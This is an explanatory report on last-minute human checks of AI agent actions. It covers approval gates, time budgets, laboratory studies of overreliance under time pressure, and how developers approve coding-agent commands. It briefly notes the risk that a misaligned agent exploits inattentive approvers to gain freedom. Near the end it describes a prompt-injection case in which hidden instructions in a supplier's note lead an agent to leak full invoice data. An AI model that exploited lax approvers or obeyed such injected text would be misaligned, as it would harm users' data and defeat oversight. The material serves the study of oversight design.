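# Deadline pressure and last-minute human checks on AI actions

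## What a last-minute check is, and how time affects it

Many automated systems ask a person for a decision just before they act. An AI agent, for example, is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer by itself. Suppose a user tells one to free some disk space. The agent searches the drive, picks out a folder of 1,240 old files and asks whether to delete them. The user can read the list, open a few of the files, and press yes or no. If the user presses yes, the agent deletes the files a second later, and they can't be recovered without a backup.

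Pilots, drivers, weapon operators and the officials who review drugs and patents all face some version of that question, sometimes with months to answer and sometimes with seconds. It matters whether people catch fewer mistakes in these last-minute checks than they would have caught earlier and, if so, why. Time pressure is the obvious explanation, but it may play no part in the files example, because the agent will wait all night for an answer.

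### Gates, windows and takeovers

The question about the files is an approval gate, a point where an automated system stops until a person says yes. If the message instead read "Deleting 1,240 files in 30 seconds" above a cancel button, the user would have a veto window, a limited time in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. A user who didn't respond would then lose the files, which an approval gate would have kept. A takeover request is a signal that a person must take control back from an automated system. For example, an automated car that loses track of the lane markings prompts the driver to steer while the car is still moving.

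Engineers have had a common scale for such arrangements since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank developed it for the remote control of undersea machines, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house AI agents by risk. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a ten-level version that describes what a machine does for its human supervisor. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the supervisor approves", and at level 6 it "allows the supervisor a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". From level 7 upwards the machine acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much the supervisor learns afterwards, down to nothing at level 10.

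An approval gate therefore sits at level 5 and a veto window at level 6. The levels are adjacent, but if the user has gone to make coffee, the action on the 1,240 files goes ahead only under the veto window. A takeover request has no level of its own because it is a sudden drop from one of the upper levels towards level 1. The scale offers little guidance on such moves, and Dekker and Woods object that it does not specify how the supervisor should decide when to step in or when to back off again.

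Two broader terms describe much the same arrangements. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only after a person agrees. Under management by exception, the machine acts by itself and a person steps in only when something looks wrong. The idea of managing by exception comes from factory management. Frederick Taylor recommended in 1911 that managers receive condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out the unusually good and bad results, and in the 1970s control engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer. Level 5 is management by consent. Level 6 is best seen as management by exception with a warning, because the action can go ahead without any response from the person.

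The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task mattered less. This is partly sensible, since giving consent takes attention and a busy pilot has little to spare. But it also means that pilots are less inclined to check in the hurried conditions in which mistakes are likely.

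Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether models like this scale predict how people perform, and whether they are useful for designing highly automated systems. The doubt seems fair for last-minute checks, since two approval gates can both sit at level 5 even if one lists every file name and waits, while the other shows only a number in the middle of a video call. The levels are more useful for describing checks than for predicting performance, and recent writing on AI agents uses similar levels largely for description. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or sign-off on a consequential action.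 An observer can read the logs and switch everything off in an emergency. Neither role quite matches the veto window of level 6.

Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that can do so only after its user clicks to approve. The second agent will score as safer on a test that counts unaided success, but the two carry about the same risk if the user clicks without much thought. This concern is relevant to every approval gate.

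### The time budget

The time budget of a check runs from the moment a person is alerted to the point of no return, after which nobody can stop or undo the action without unacceptable expense or harm. For the veto window on the files, the budget is 30 seconds if deletion is final and perhaps 30 days if the files go to a recycle bin first. An approval gate has no time limit of its own, but circumstances may impose one. For example, if the disk fills up at midnight and a database stops working, a user who hasn't approved the deletion by then has in effect refused it.

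Against this budget stands the time that the person needs. Analysts of nuclear plants have a useful way of dividing it. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2022, breaks a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution, with coordination between teams as a fifth part where several teams share the job. For one person at a screen this comes to noticing, understanding, deciding and acting, and the check can work only if

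time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget.

Suppose the user is typing an email when the 30-second countdown appears. She takes 12 seconds to notice it, 10 to work out which folder it refers to, 6 to decide, and 4 to find the cancel button. That adds up to 32 seconds, so the files are deleted even though her decision was right and no single step was slow.

Noticing an error can use up a surprising share of the time available to correct it. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had recently accepted an unexpected change of approach and were already short of time. They wanted to fly to a radio beacon named ROZO but entered only the letter R, which stood for a different beacon nearly 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned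 towards that beacon while descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realise that they were heading the wrong way, and the aircraft later struck the terrain.

Averages are a poor guide to whether a time budget is long enough. If the user needs 25 seconds on average, and her times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, a 30-second window will be too short about one time in six. The NRC method therefore uses whole distributions to estimate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. It separately estimates the probability that people will fail to notice, understand, decide or act for other reasons. These include stress and time pressure, which means having, or feeling that one has, less time than a decision needs. The separation is worth keeping because a person can feel hurried and judge badly with minutes to spare, or stay calm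 and still run out of time.

### Speed against accuracy

The sum above uses a fixed time for deciding. In practice, people can decide faster by settling for less evidence, but they make more errors. The standard mathematical account of this trade-off is the drift-diffusion model, which *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes in detail.

Think of a person choosing between two answers, with a running total of the evidence that starts at zero. In each instant the total moves by a small steady amount towards the right answer, the drift v, and by a random amount of typical size s, the noise. When the total reaches a threshold at plus a, the person gives one answer, and when it reaches minus a, the other. On most occasions the drift carries the total to the correct threshold. Sometimes a run of misleading noise takes it to the wrong one first. The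 model then gives

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²).

The threshold a is the part that a person can adjust, and it represents how much evidence is enough to decide. With v and s both set to 1, halving a from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.23 and raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. Raising a to 2 lowers the error rate to 2% but increases the mean time to 1.93, so each percentage point of accuracy takes more time to gain as the threshold rises.

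The error rate also depends on whether the person or an outside signal ends the deliberation. Suppose the person has no threshold and must answer when a signal comes at a fixed time T, choosing the option the evidence favors at that moment. The error rate is then Φ(−(v/s)√T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below gives this error rate with T set to the mean times of the self-paced decisions.

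| Threshold a | Mean decision time | Errors, self-paced | Errors, stopped by a clock at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2% | 8% |

A fixed stop performs worse in every row, although both methods take the same time on average. A person using a threshold stops early when the evidence is clear and continues when it is not, whereas a fixed stop gives easy and hard cases the same amount of time. Reaching a 12% error rate takes 1.39 units of time with a fixed stop and 0.76 with a threshold. An approval gate without a time limit resembles the threshold method. A veto window falls between the two because the user can answer at any moment until it closes.

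These numbers do not carry over well to a person reviewing an agent's plan. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) restricts the model to decisions that take a single step and last on average less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds. In one of the paper's experiments, 14 students watched moving dots and judged whether the overall movement was to the left or right, in some blocks as quickly as possible and in others as accurately as possible. The instruction to hurry cut median response times by 120 to 200 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. A lower threshold was enough to explain the change. Hurrying can therefore have only a small effect on accuracy, even in the laboratory task that the model fits best. The jump from 12% to 27% depends on the values chosen for the example, so it illustrates the trade-off but does not predict how a user would handle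 a list of 1,240 files.

Reviewing a plan also differs from watching dots because a reviewer can open a file, search for a name or ask a colleague, and so improve the evidence instead of waiting for more of it. Hurry affects that search too. Olson cites a review of studies of judgement under time pressure, in which people used less information or used it more superficially, gave the most important sources extra weight, and tended to stick to one strategy. A user who has decided that the folder contains old logs may skim the list and never look for the one file that is something else.

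### Four causes of failure

People sometimes approve a harmful action at the last moment because they don't have enough time to check it. Three other causes can lead to the same result no matter how much time they have, and each needs a different remedy.

In the simplest case, the person has less time than the check needs, or lowers their decision threshold to fit the time available. Adding seconds should help in this case.

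Whether a check comes late depends on what the person can still change. Suppose an agent spends three hours reorganising a drive and asks its only question at the end, before deleting the originals. The user has a week to reply. If she now sees that the new arrangement is wrong, refusing saves the originals but leaves her with two sets of files and three wasted hours, so she may well approve something she would have stopped at the start. More time to reply wouldn't help her, but an earlier question would have. Dekker and Woods write that waiting for more evidence makes a supervisor's assessment more accurate, but the situation may meanwhile become harder to put right. The air traffic controllers they studied found early and late intervention difficult for different reasons. They also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could not tell how their intervention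 would interact with corrections the machinery was already making, and frequently let faults grow.

A deadline with a penalty gives a person a personal interest in answering on time. The user has an hour, which is ample, but if the disk is still full at six o'clock, a client's report will fail and her manager will want to know why. She would face the consequences of a late answer today, while a wrong approval may not be discovered for months, if ever. This puts pressure on her to approve whatever the evidence, and the pressure grows as six o'clock approaches. This is an example of a deadline effect, a change in when or how well people decide as a fixed time limit approaches. Changing who bears the consequences of a delay might help more than moving the deadline to seven, which would only postpone the pressure by an hour.

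The remaining cause is repetition. A user who has already approved ninety-nine harmless deletions is no longer neutral about the hundredth. The drift-diffusion model can show part of this effect. In another experiment by Ratcliff and McKoon, 17 students knew that three quarters of the trials in a block would go one way. They began each decision with the running total closer to the threshold for the likelier answer, about a third of the distance between the two thresholds away from it instead of half. If the same shift occurs in a check where a, v and s all equal 1 and three requests in four are harmless, the user approves 25% of the harmful actions instead of 12%. False stops, in which she blocks a harmless action, fall from 12% to 5%. Her overall error rate falls slightly, from 12% to 10%, so leaning toward approval is a reasonable response to experience, but it makes her more likely to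 approve the rare harmful action that the check exists to stop.

The students kept watching the dots, but a person affected by habituation takes in less evidence to begin with. Habituation is the fading of attention to a request that keeps recurring and is nearly always harmless. Feng and colleagues list the danger of meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems for agents whose users act as approvers. They also list the risk that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could exploit an inattentive approver to gain more freedom.

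In real incidents these causes tend to occur together. A veto window may open at the end of a long automated job, for the tenth time that day, half an hour before a delivery is due, and afterwards nobody can tell which of the four causes was responsible for the harm. An experiment can vary one cause and hold the others constant. Separating the causes matters because fixing one can make another worse. For example, asking more questions earlier in the job addresses late placement, but it also gives the user more requests to get used to.

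### Why check late at all

The best argument for a late check is that the action is fully specified by then. A user who reviews the agent's plan at the start approves a phrase such as "remove old logs". Just before the action runs, the user can review the exact command, with a folder and 1,240 file names, and find any mistake introduced since the plan was approved.

Some mistakes arise only in that gap. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to Olson, the crew tried to program a descent at an angle of 3.0 degrees, but because of the autopilot's mode, the aircraft took the entry as a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. The plan was sound, so only a check on what the aircraft was about to do could have caught the mistake. A late check also spares the user questions about branches of a plan that the agent never reaches, and it can use information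 that has emerged since the work began.

People can miss an error even when it is on the screen. In the experiment reported in *Management consent human machine systems*, pilots often failed to detect conflicts in what the automation proposed, especially under time pressure. Because human monitoring is weak, Olson recommends that procedures concentrate on catching errors while people are still instructing the machine, with adequate time to do so. These early checks are compatible with last-minute ones, because a mistaken instruction is easiest to correct when the user gives it, but a mistake in carrying out a good instruction happens only later.

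The argument from detail also depends on what the gate displays and when it appears. If the message gives only the number of files, the user sees none of their names, even though the agent has them all by then. An agent can ask for approval of a consequential action only if it recognises the action as consequential, which Feng and colleagues expect to be difficult to do reliably.

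## Experiments on judging AI advice against the clock

Too little time is the easiest of the four causes of failure to reproduce in a laboratory. Experimenters give people a series of small problems, each with an AI's recommendation, make some of the recommendations wrong, and vary the number of seconds allowed. They usually want to measure overreliance, which means following a machine's advice or proposal when it is wrong.

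Many researchers expect time pressure to increase overreliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI coding tools, uses this expectation to test the measure. The researchers gave 20 people one hour to build a web application and another 20 people four hours, reasoning that a valid measure should give the hurried group higher scores. They describe the evidence for this expectation as robust, but the experiments they cite had more mixed results.

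### Why deference can look like good judgement

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 90 fine and 10 harmful. When the user checks a proposal, she judges it correctly 80% of the time, whether it is fine or harmful. She approves any proposal she doesn't check.

| Proposals she approves unchecked | Correct decisions | Harmful actions stopped | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8 of 10 | 18 |
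| Half | 85 | 4 of 10 | 9 |
| All | 90 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

If d is the share she approves unchecked, h her accuracy when she checks, and a the share of proposals that are fine, then

share of correct decisions = (1 − d)h + da

share of harmful actions stopped = (1 − d)h.

The agent is right more often than she is, so skipping checks raises her accuracy, but she also stops fewer harmful actions. Checking everything leaves 18 false stops and 2 harmful approvals, while checking nothing makes her 90% accurate but lets all 10 harmful actions through. Checking nothing is therefore better only if a harmful approval is less than 2.25 times as bad as a false stop. Wrongly approving an irreversible deletion is probably much worse than that.

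Accuracy alone doesn't show whether users are judging the AI's advice well or have stopped judging it, so experiments also have to record what people do when the AI is wrong.

### Prescribing medicine to aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked paid online participants to choose one medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. Every alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For example, a rule might call for tranquilizers if the alien had migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. If low blood pressure wasn't on the list, the participant had to work it out from another rule. Two medicines were acceptable for each alien. The one that accounted for more symptoms scored 1, the other 0.5, and anything else 0.

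The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It gave a worked-out symptom as its reason. Some participants saw this advice together with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, and could then change their answer. A smaller group had no advice, and a fourth group received a random mixture of the three arrangements.

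Participants under time pressure saw two countdown clocks, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle. The puzzle clock started at 60 seconds, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then continued into negative numbers. Participants who had answered before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to reconsider. There was no penalty for running over on an individual puzzle, so the experiment tested the effect of feeling hurried more than the effect of a hard deadline.

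In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Among those who saw the advice from the start, overreliance was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who had worked with the clocks kept working fast after the clocks disappeared, which spoiled the comparison. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes entirely with the clocks or entirely without them. Each cell below gives the result without clocks, then with them.

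| When the advice appeared | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | none possible |
| Before the person's answer | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

The clocks cut the time per puzzle almost in half for people who saw the advice first, and their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without advice. The advice therefore protected accuracy, as in the example of the 100 actions, but the hurried participants also agreed with more than half of the AI's poor recommendations. Overreliance rose less among people who had to answer first, and it fell in the mixed condition.

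The measure counts every match with a poor recommendation, even if the participant would have made the same choice alone. A hurried person might settle for the second-best medicine without considering the AI's advice, and hurried people did solve the puzzles less well when unaided. Some of the rise from 41% to 59% may therefore reflect poorer puzzle-solving. The smaller rise among people who answered before seeing the advice suggests that seeing it early explains much of the rest.

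Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without clocks. In the first experiment, however, overreliance in a participant's opening block predicted overreliance in the remaining three only when that block had clocks. That comparison is based on only 41 people, but it suggests that a relaxed trial may be a poor way to choose reviewers for hurried work. Personality questionnaires were not much help either.

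Only the less reliant participants scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice. Sorting people by their errors and then comparing their accuracy is partly circular, but the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people using the first half of the session and scored them on the second.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may help the reliant group most. In an exploratory analysis of the mixture under time pressure, reliant people scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. But answering first took longer, averaging 66 seconds across all puzzles in that mixture, compared with 43 seconds when the advice came first.

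### Time to look and time to reconsider

When people answer before they see the advice, an experimenter can shorten either the time they have to look at the problem or the time they have to reconsider their answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied both in spatial reasoning and counting tasks. The effect of the time for looking at the problem depended on the task. Participants followed the AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion, which contradicts the simple claim that time pressure makes people defer.

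The time it takes to change an answer could explain both this result and the alien puzzles. Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer is already in front of them, which is their own if they have committed to one, or the AI's if they have none and it is on the screen. A user at an approval gate usually has no answer of her own, because the agent has already chosen the action and she hasn't thought about it until the question appears.

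In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and varied nothing else. After the faces disappeared, participants judged whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

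Calculating from the reported averages, people were right about 63% of the time before seeing the system's verdict if they had looked for 2 seconds, and about 68% if they had looked for 10. After they saw the verdict, their accuracy rose to 77.6% and 79.8%. Good advice therefore helped hurried people most and removed more than half of the accuracy gap, but people with the system's help still did worse than the system would have done alone.

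Participants changed their verdict in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials. Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance under pressure, but they also note that people who make more mistakes will disagree with an accurate system more often. In the 2-second condition, first answers were wrong about 15% more often and people switched about 20% more often. Most of the extra switching could therefore come from more frequent disagreement, even if people were little more willing to defer.

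A human check matters more when the system is wrong. On the pairs it got wrong, seeing its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44% of its initial level in the 2-second condition, 45% in the 5-second condition and 31% in the 10-second condition. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors per person in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

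Confidence had a clearer influence. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's verdict in 33% of trials when it was wrong and 30% when it was right. Those who felt sure switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases. The faces were no longer visible, so participants could check the verdict only against their memory, and those who were unsure had little reason to resist it.

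### Experts who moved further towards the AI

Most participants in these experiments were amateurs, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 trained pathology experts on a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

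The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. But in about 7% of the aided judgements, an expert whose original estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the level required for one kind of DNA test, switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but when they happened, the estimates were further from the truth and the experts gave more weight to the AI's number.

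An earlier paper on the task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), measured how much weight experts gave the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. An expert whose own estimate was 20% and who saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 30% without pressure and 31% with it. The paper analyses 560 estimates, exactly the number 28 experts would produce by each judging 20 images, so it probably draws on the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

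A shift of that size will rarely change a yes-or-no decision, because it matters only when the person is already close to the threshold. This may be why pressure affected the size of the errors but not their number. The design also leaves some doubt about the 7%. Experts vary a good deal on this task, and without a second unaided round nobody can tell how many would have changed their decision after two weeks anyway.

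### Spending the seconds where they are needed

If extra time reduces overreliance, a designer could give people more time on the AI's doubtful recommendations. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. Their AI was primitive by today's standards, a statistical formula that predicted from a handful of facts whether a student would pass a class. They were studying anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust too little.

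In their first experiment, 47 online workers saw each student's details and the AI's prediction for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and could not move on early. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate. They reversed eight correct predictions of medium difficulty, choosing cases in which a participant who had learned the task could spot the mistake. Participants rejected 48% of these predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. This is the most direct evidence here that having more time makes people better at catching errors.

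The second experiment, with 479 people, tested a policy based on this. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. This did not improve overall accuracy, which was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% for a group that always had 17.5 seconds and 61.9% for people who saw no AI predictions.

When the AI made a wrong prediction with low confidence, people without the AI got 61.8% of cases right in 25 seconds, while people who saw its answer got 37.5% right in the same time. Telling them that the AI's confidence was low raised this to 43.8%. Most of the harm from seeing a wrong answer therefore remained despite the extra time, and a reviewer might do better by forming a view before looking at the proposal.

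The time limits also seem to have influenced trust. When the AI was confident, people who had 10 seconds under the new policy agreed with it less often (84% of the time) than people who always had 17.5 seconds (88%). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had come to distrust the AI because they had more time only for its weaker predictions.

### When pressure helps, and when advice doesn't

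The idea that pressure could improve decisions predates current AI. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable automated aid and performed worse than it did. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and did as well as it or better. In the example of the 100 actions, this is a move towards the bottom row, where accuracy is highest and nobody stops a harmful action. As its title indicates, the later paper found that the benefits were limited.

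Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that people relied less on automation when time was short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, emphasise that time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid and that participants accepted many incorrect recommendations. Both accounts can be true, since people under time pressure can follow an aid less often and still follow it too often when it is wrong.

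Another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that 90.4% of answers were correct under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the drop came from missed items, with a smaller increase in false alarms. Misses are the worse error in a safety check, because a missed item corresponds to a harmful action that goes ahead. Participants were also slightly less accurate with the automated aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), so advice does not always compensate for lost time.

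In a simulated medical search task, by contrast, an aid did offset the pressure. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* examined whether an aid could neutralise the harm that time pressure does to visual search. Hua and colleagues report that a highly reliable aid did reduce the harm, but that hurried participants with the aid searched less of the image. Their scores held up because the aid was reliable, but they had seen less of the evidence they would need to catch its mistakes.

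### From advice to approval

Most of these tasks differ from approving an agent's action in ways that could make the real check either easier or harder. The alien puzzles showed every relevant fact on one screen, and the face-matching task removed the evidence before the advice appeared. A user asked to approve an action on 1,240 files can open some of them, but she may not know which ones to open. She may also have background knowledge that most of the participants lacked, such as what the files are for.

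The AI also made frequent errors in the laboratory. Its recommendation was wrong or second-best in 40% of the alien puzzles, and its prediction was wrong in about 42% of the cases in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment. People who see that many errors have good reason to stay alert. But if only one proposal in a hundred is harmful, a user who approves everything will be right 99% of the time, and her record may not show her that she has stopped checking.

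A 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft comes closer to an approval gate. As Salatino and colleagues describe it, participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting the automation's choice. They had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision, and detected fewer of the automation's errors with the shorter limit. In this case, less time did weaken a yes-or-no check, although the vehicles were simulated.

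Salatino and colleagues put 36 military cadets and officers in the role of drone operators, who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. They report no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked. Ratings of personal responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100, fell from 73.3 to 70.8 under the shorter limit, and from 75.2 to 69.1 when an AI gave advice. Salatino and colleagues treat the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that hurry leads to overreliance, but the support is weak because they don't report how often participants followed wrong advice. If a participant didn't answer in time, the simulation moved on to the next case, whereas under a veto window the attack would have gone ahead.

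## Developers approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents write and run software on a user's computer, and a developer using one may answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day. These approval gates usually have no countdown, so a short time limit can't explain the mistakes developers make in answering them.

In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the language model can change a file only by writing a request, such as a shell command (a line of text that tells the operating system what to do). A surrounding program checks the request against a set of rules, then runs it, refuses it or shows it to the user. The model receives the result and writes its next request. A long job can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

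Anthropic's guide *permission modes* describes a manual mode in which the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and choose not to be asked again. According to Anthropic, that last choice lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but is permanent within the project for a shell command. A user who chooses it in a hurry can therefore remove a check they would have wanted months later.

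### What users approve and what they send back

Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users could approve this many prompts without being careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

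Claude Code can also plan a whole job before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they are clearly willing to disagree with the agent. But there are many reasonable ways to build software, and users normally ask for changes to a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", so many rejections are probably matters of taste. The 39% rate suggests that people read plans, but it is a poor guide to how many commands they should refuse.

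Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% who allow interpreters such as Python, which has much the same effect because interpreters can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

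Developers report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures may be worse.

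Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not seem to be much more careful about approving its commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. They found that 64% often approved at least one type this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code afterwards does not replace checking the command, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

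Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve more freely see more go wrong. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

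### One dangerous command

Surveys and approval rates can't show how many dangerous commands get past a reviewer, because nobody knows how many there were. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

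The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both blocked, only one blocked, or neither blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

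Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught 6. Because the testers approved nearly everything, requiring approval from both them and auto mode would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to ordinary work. The code wasn't the testers' own, and they could reasonably have assumed that the test environment was disposable. A developer whose own files are at stake has more reason to check commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. But the testers knew that someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful.

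Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since its article announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans and credited the feature with higher output. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the article, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people down but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. The testers' lack of a stake could not easily explain a gap as large as 75 percentage points, but a study by someone without a commercial interest would be more convincing.

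### Habit or hurry

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic mentions no time limit on the prompts, so the decline fits habituation better than deadline pressure.

Tiredness would produce the same pattern as habituation. Testers who click through without reading may also get further in a session, so the late group could contain more people who had never been careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

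The decline also explains few of the misses. If the testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, only 36 more of the 910 they missed. The other misses need an explanation that applies from the start of a session. The testers may already have had a habit of approving after years of similar prompts, or they may not have cared about the code or understood the command.

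In real work, developers face deadlines that the study left out. Describing a time when they had three hours to deliver something, one developer told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Missing these deadlines carries a penalty, and they apply even when the approval prompt has no countdown.

Because of such pressures, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating past approvals as a record of what users want. Some proposed systems learn from a user's answers and approve similar requests automatically. If the user approved the first fifty requests because she was tired or late, the system would learn to repeat approvals she hadn't really thought about.

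### How long people take, and what they can see

Anthropic's figures don't include how long users take to answer. The available times come from simulated tasks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

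Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

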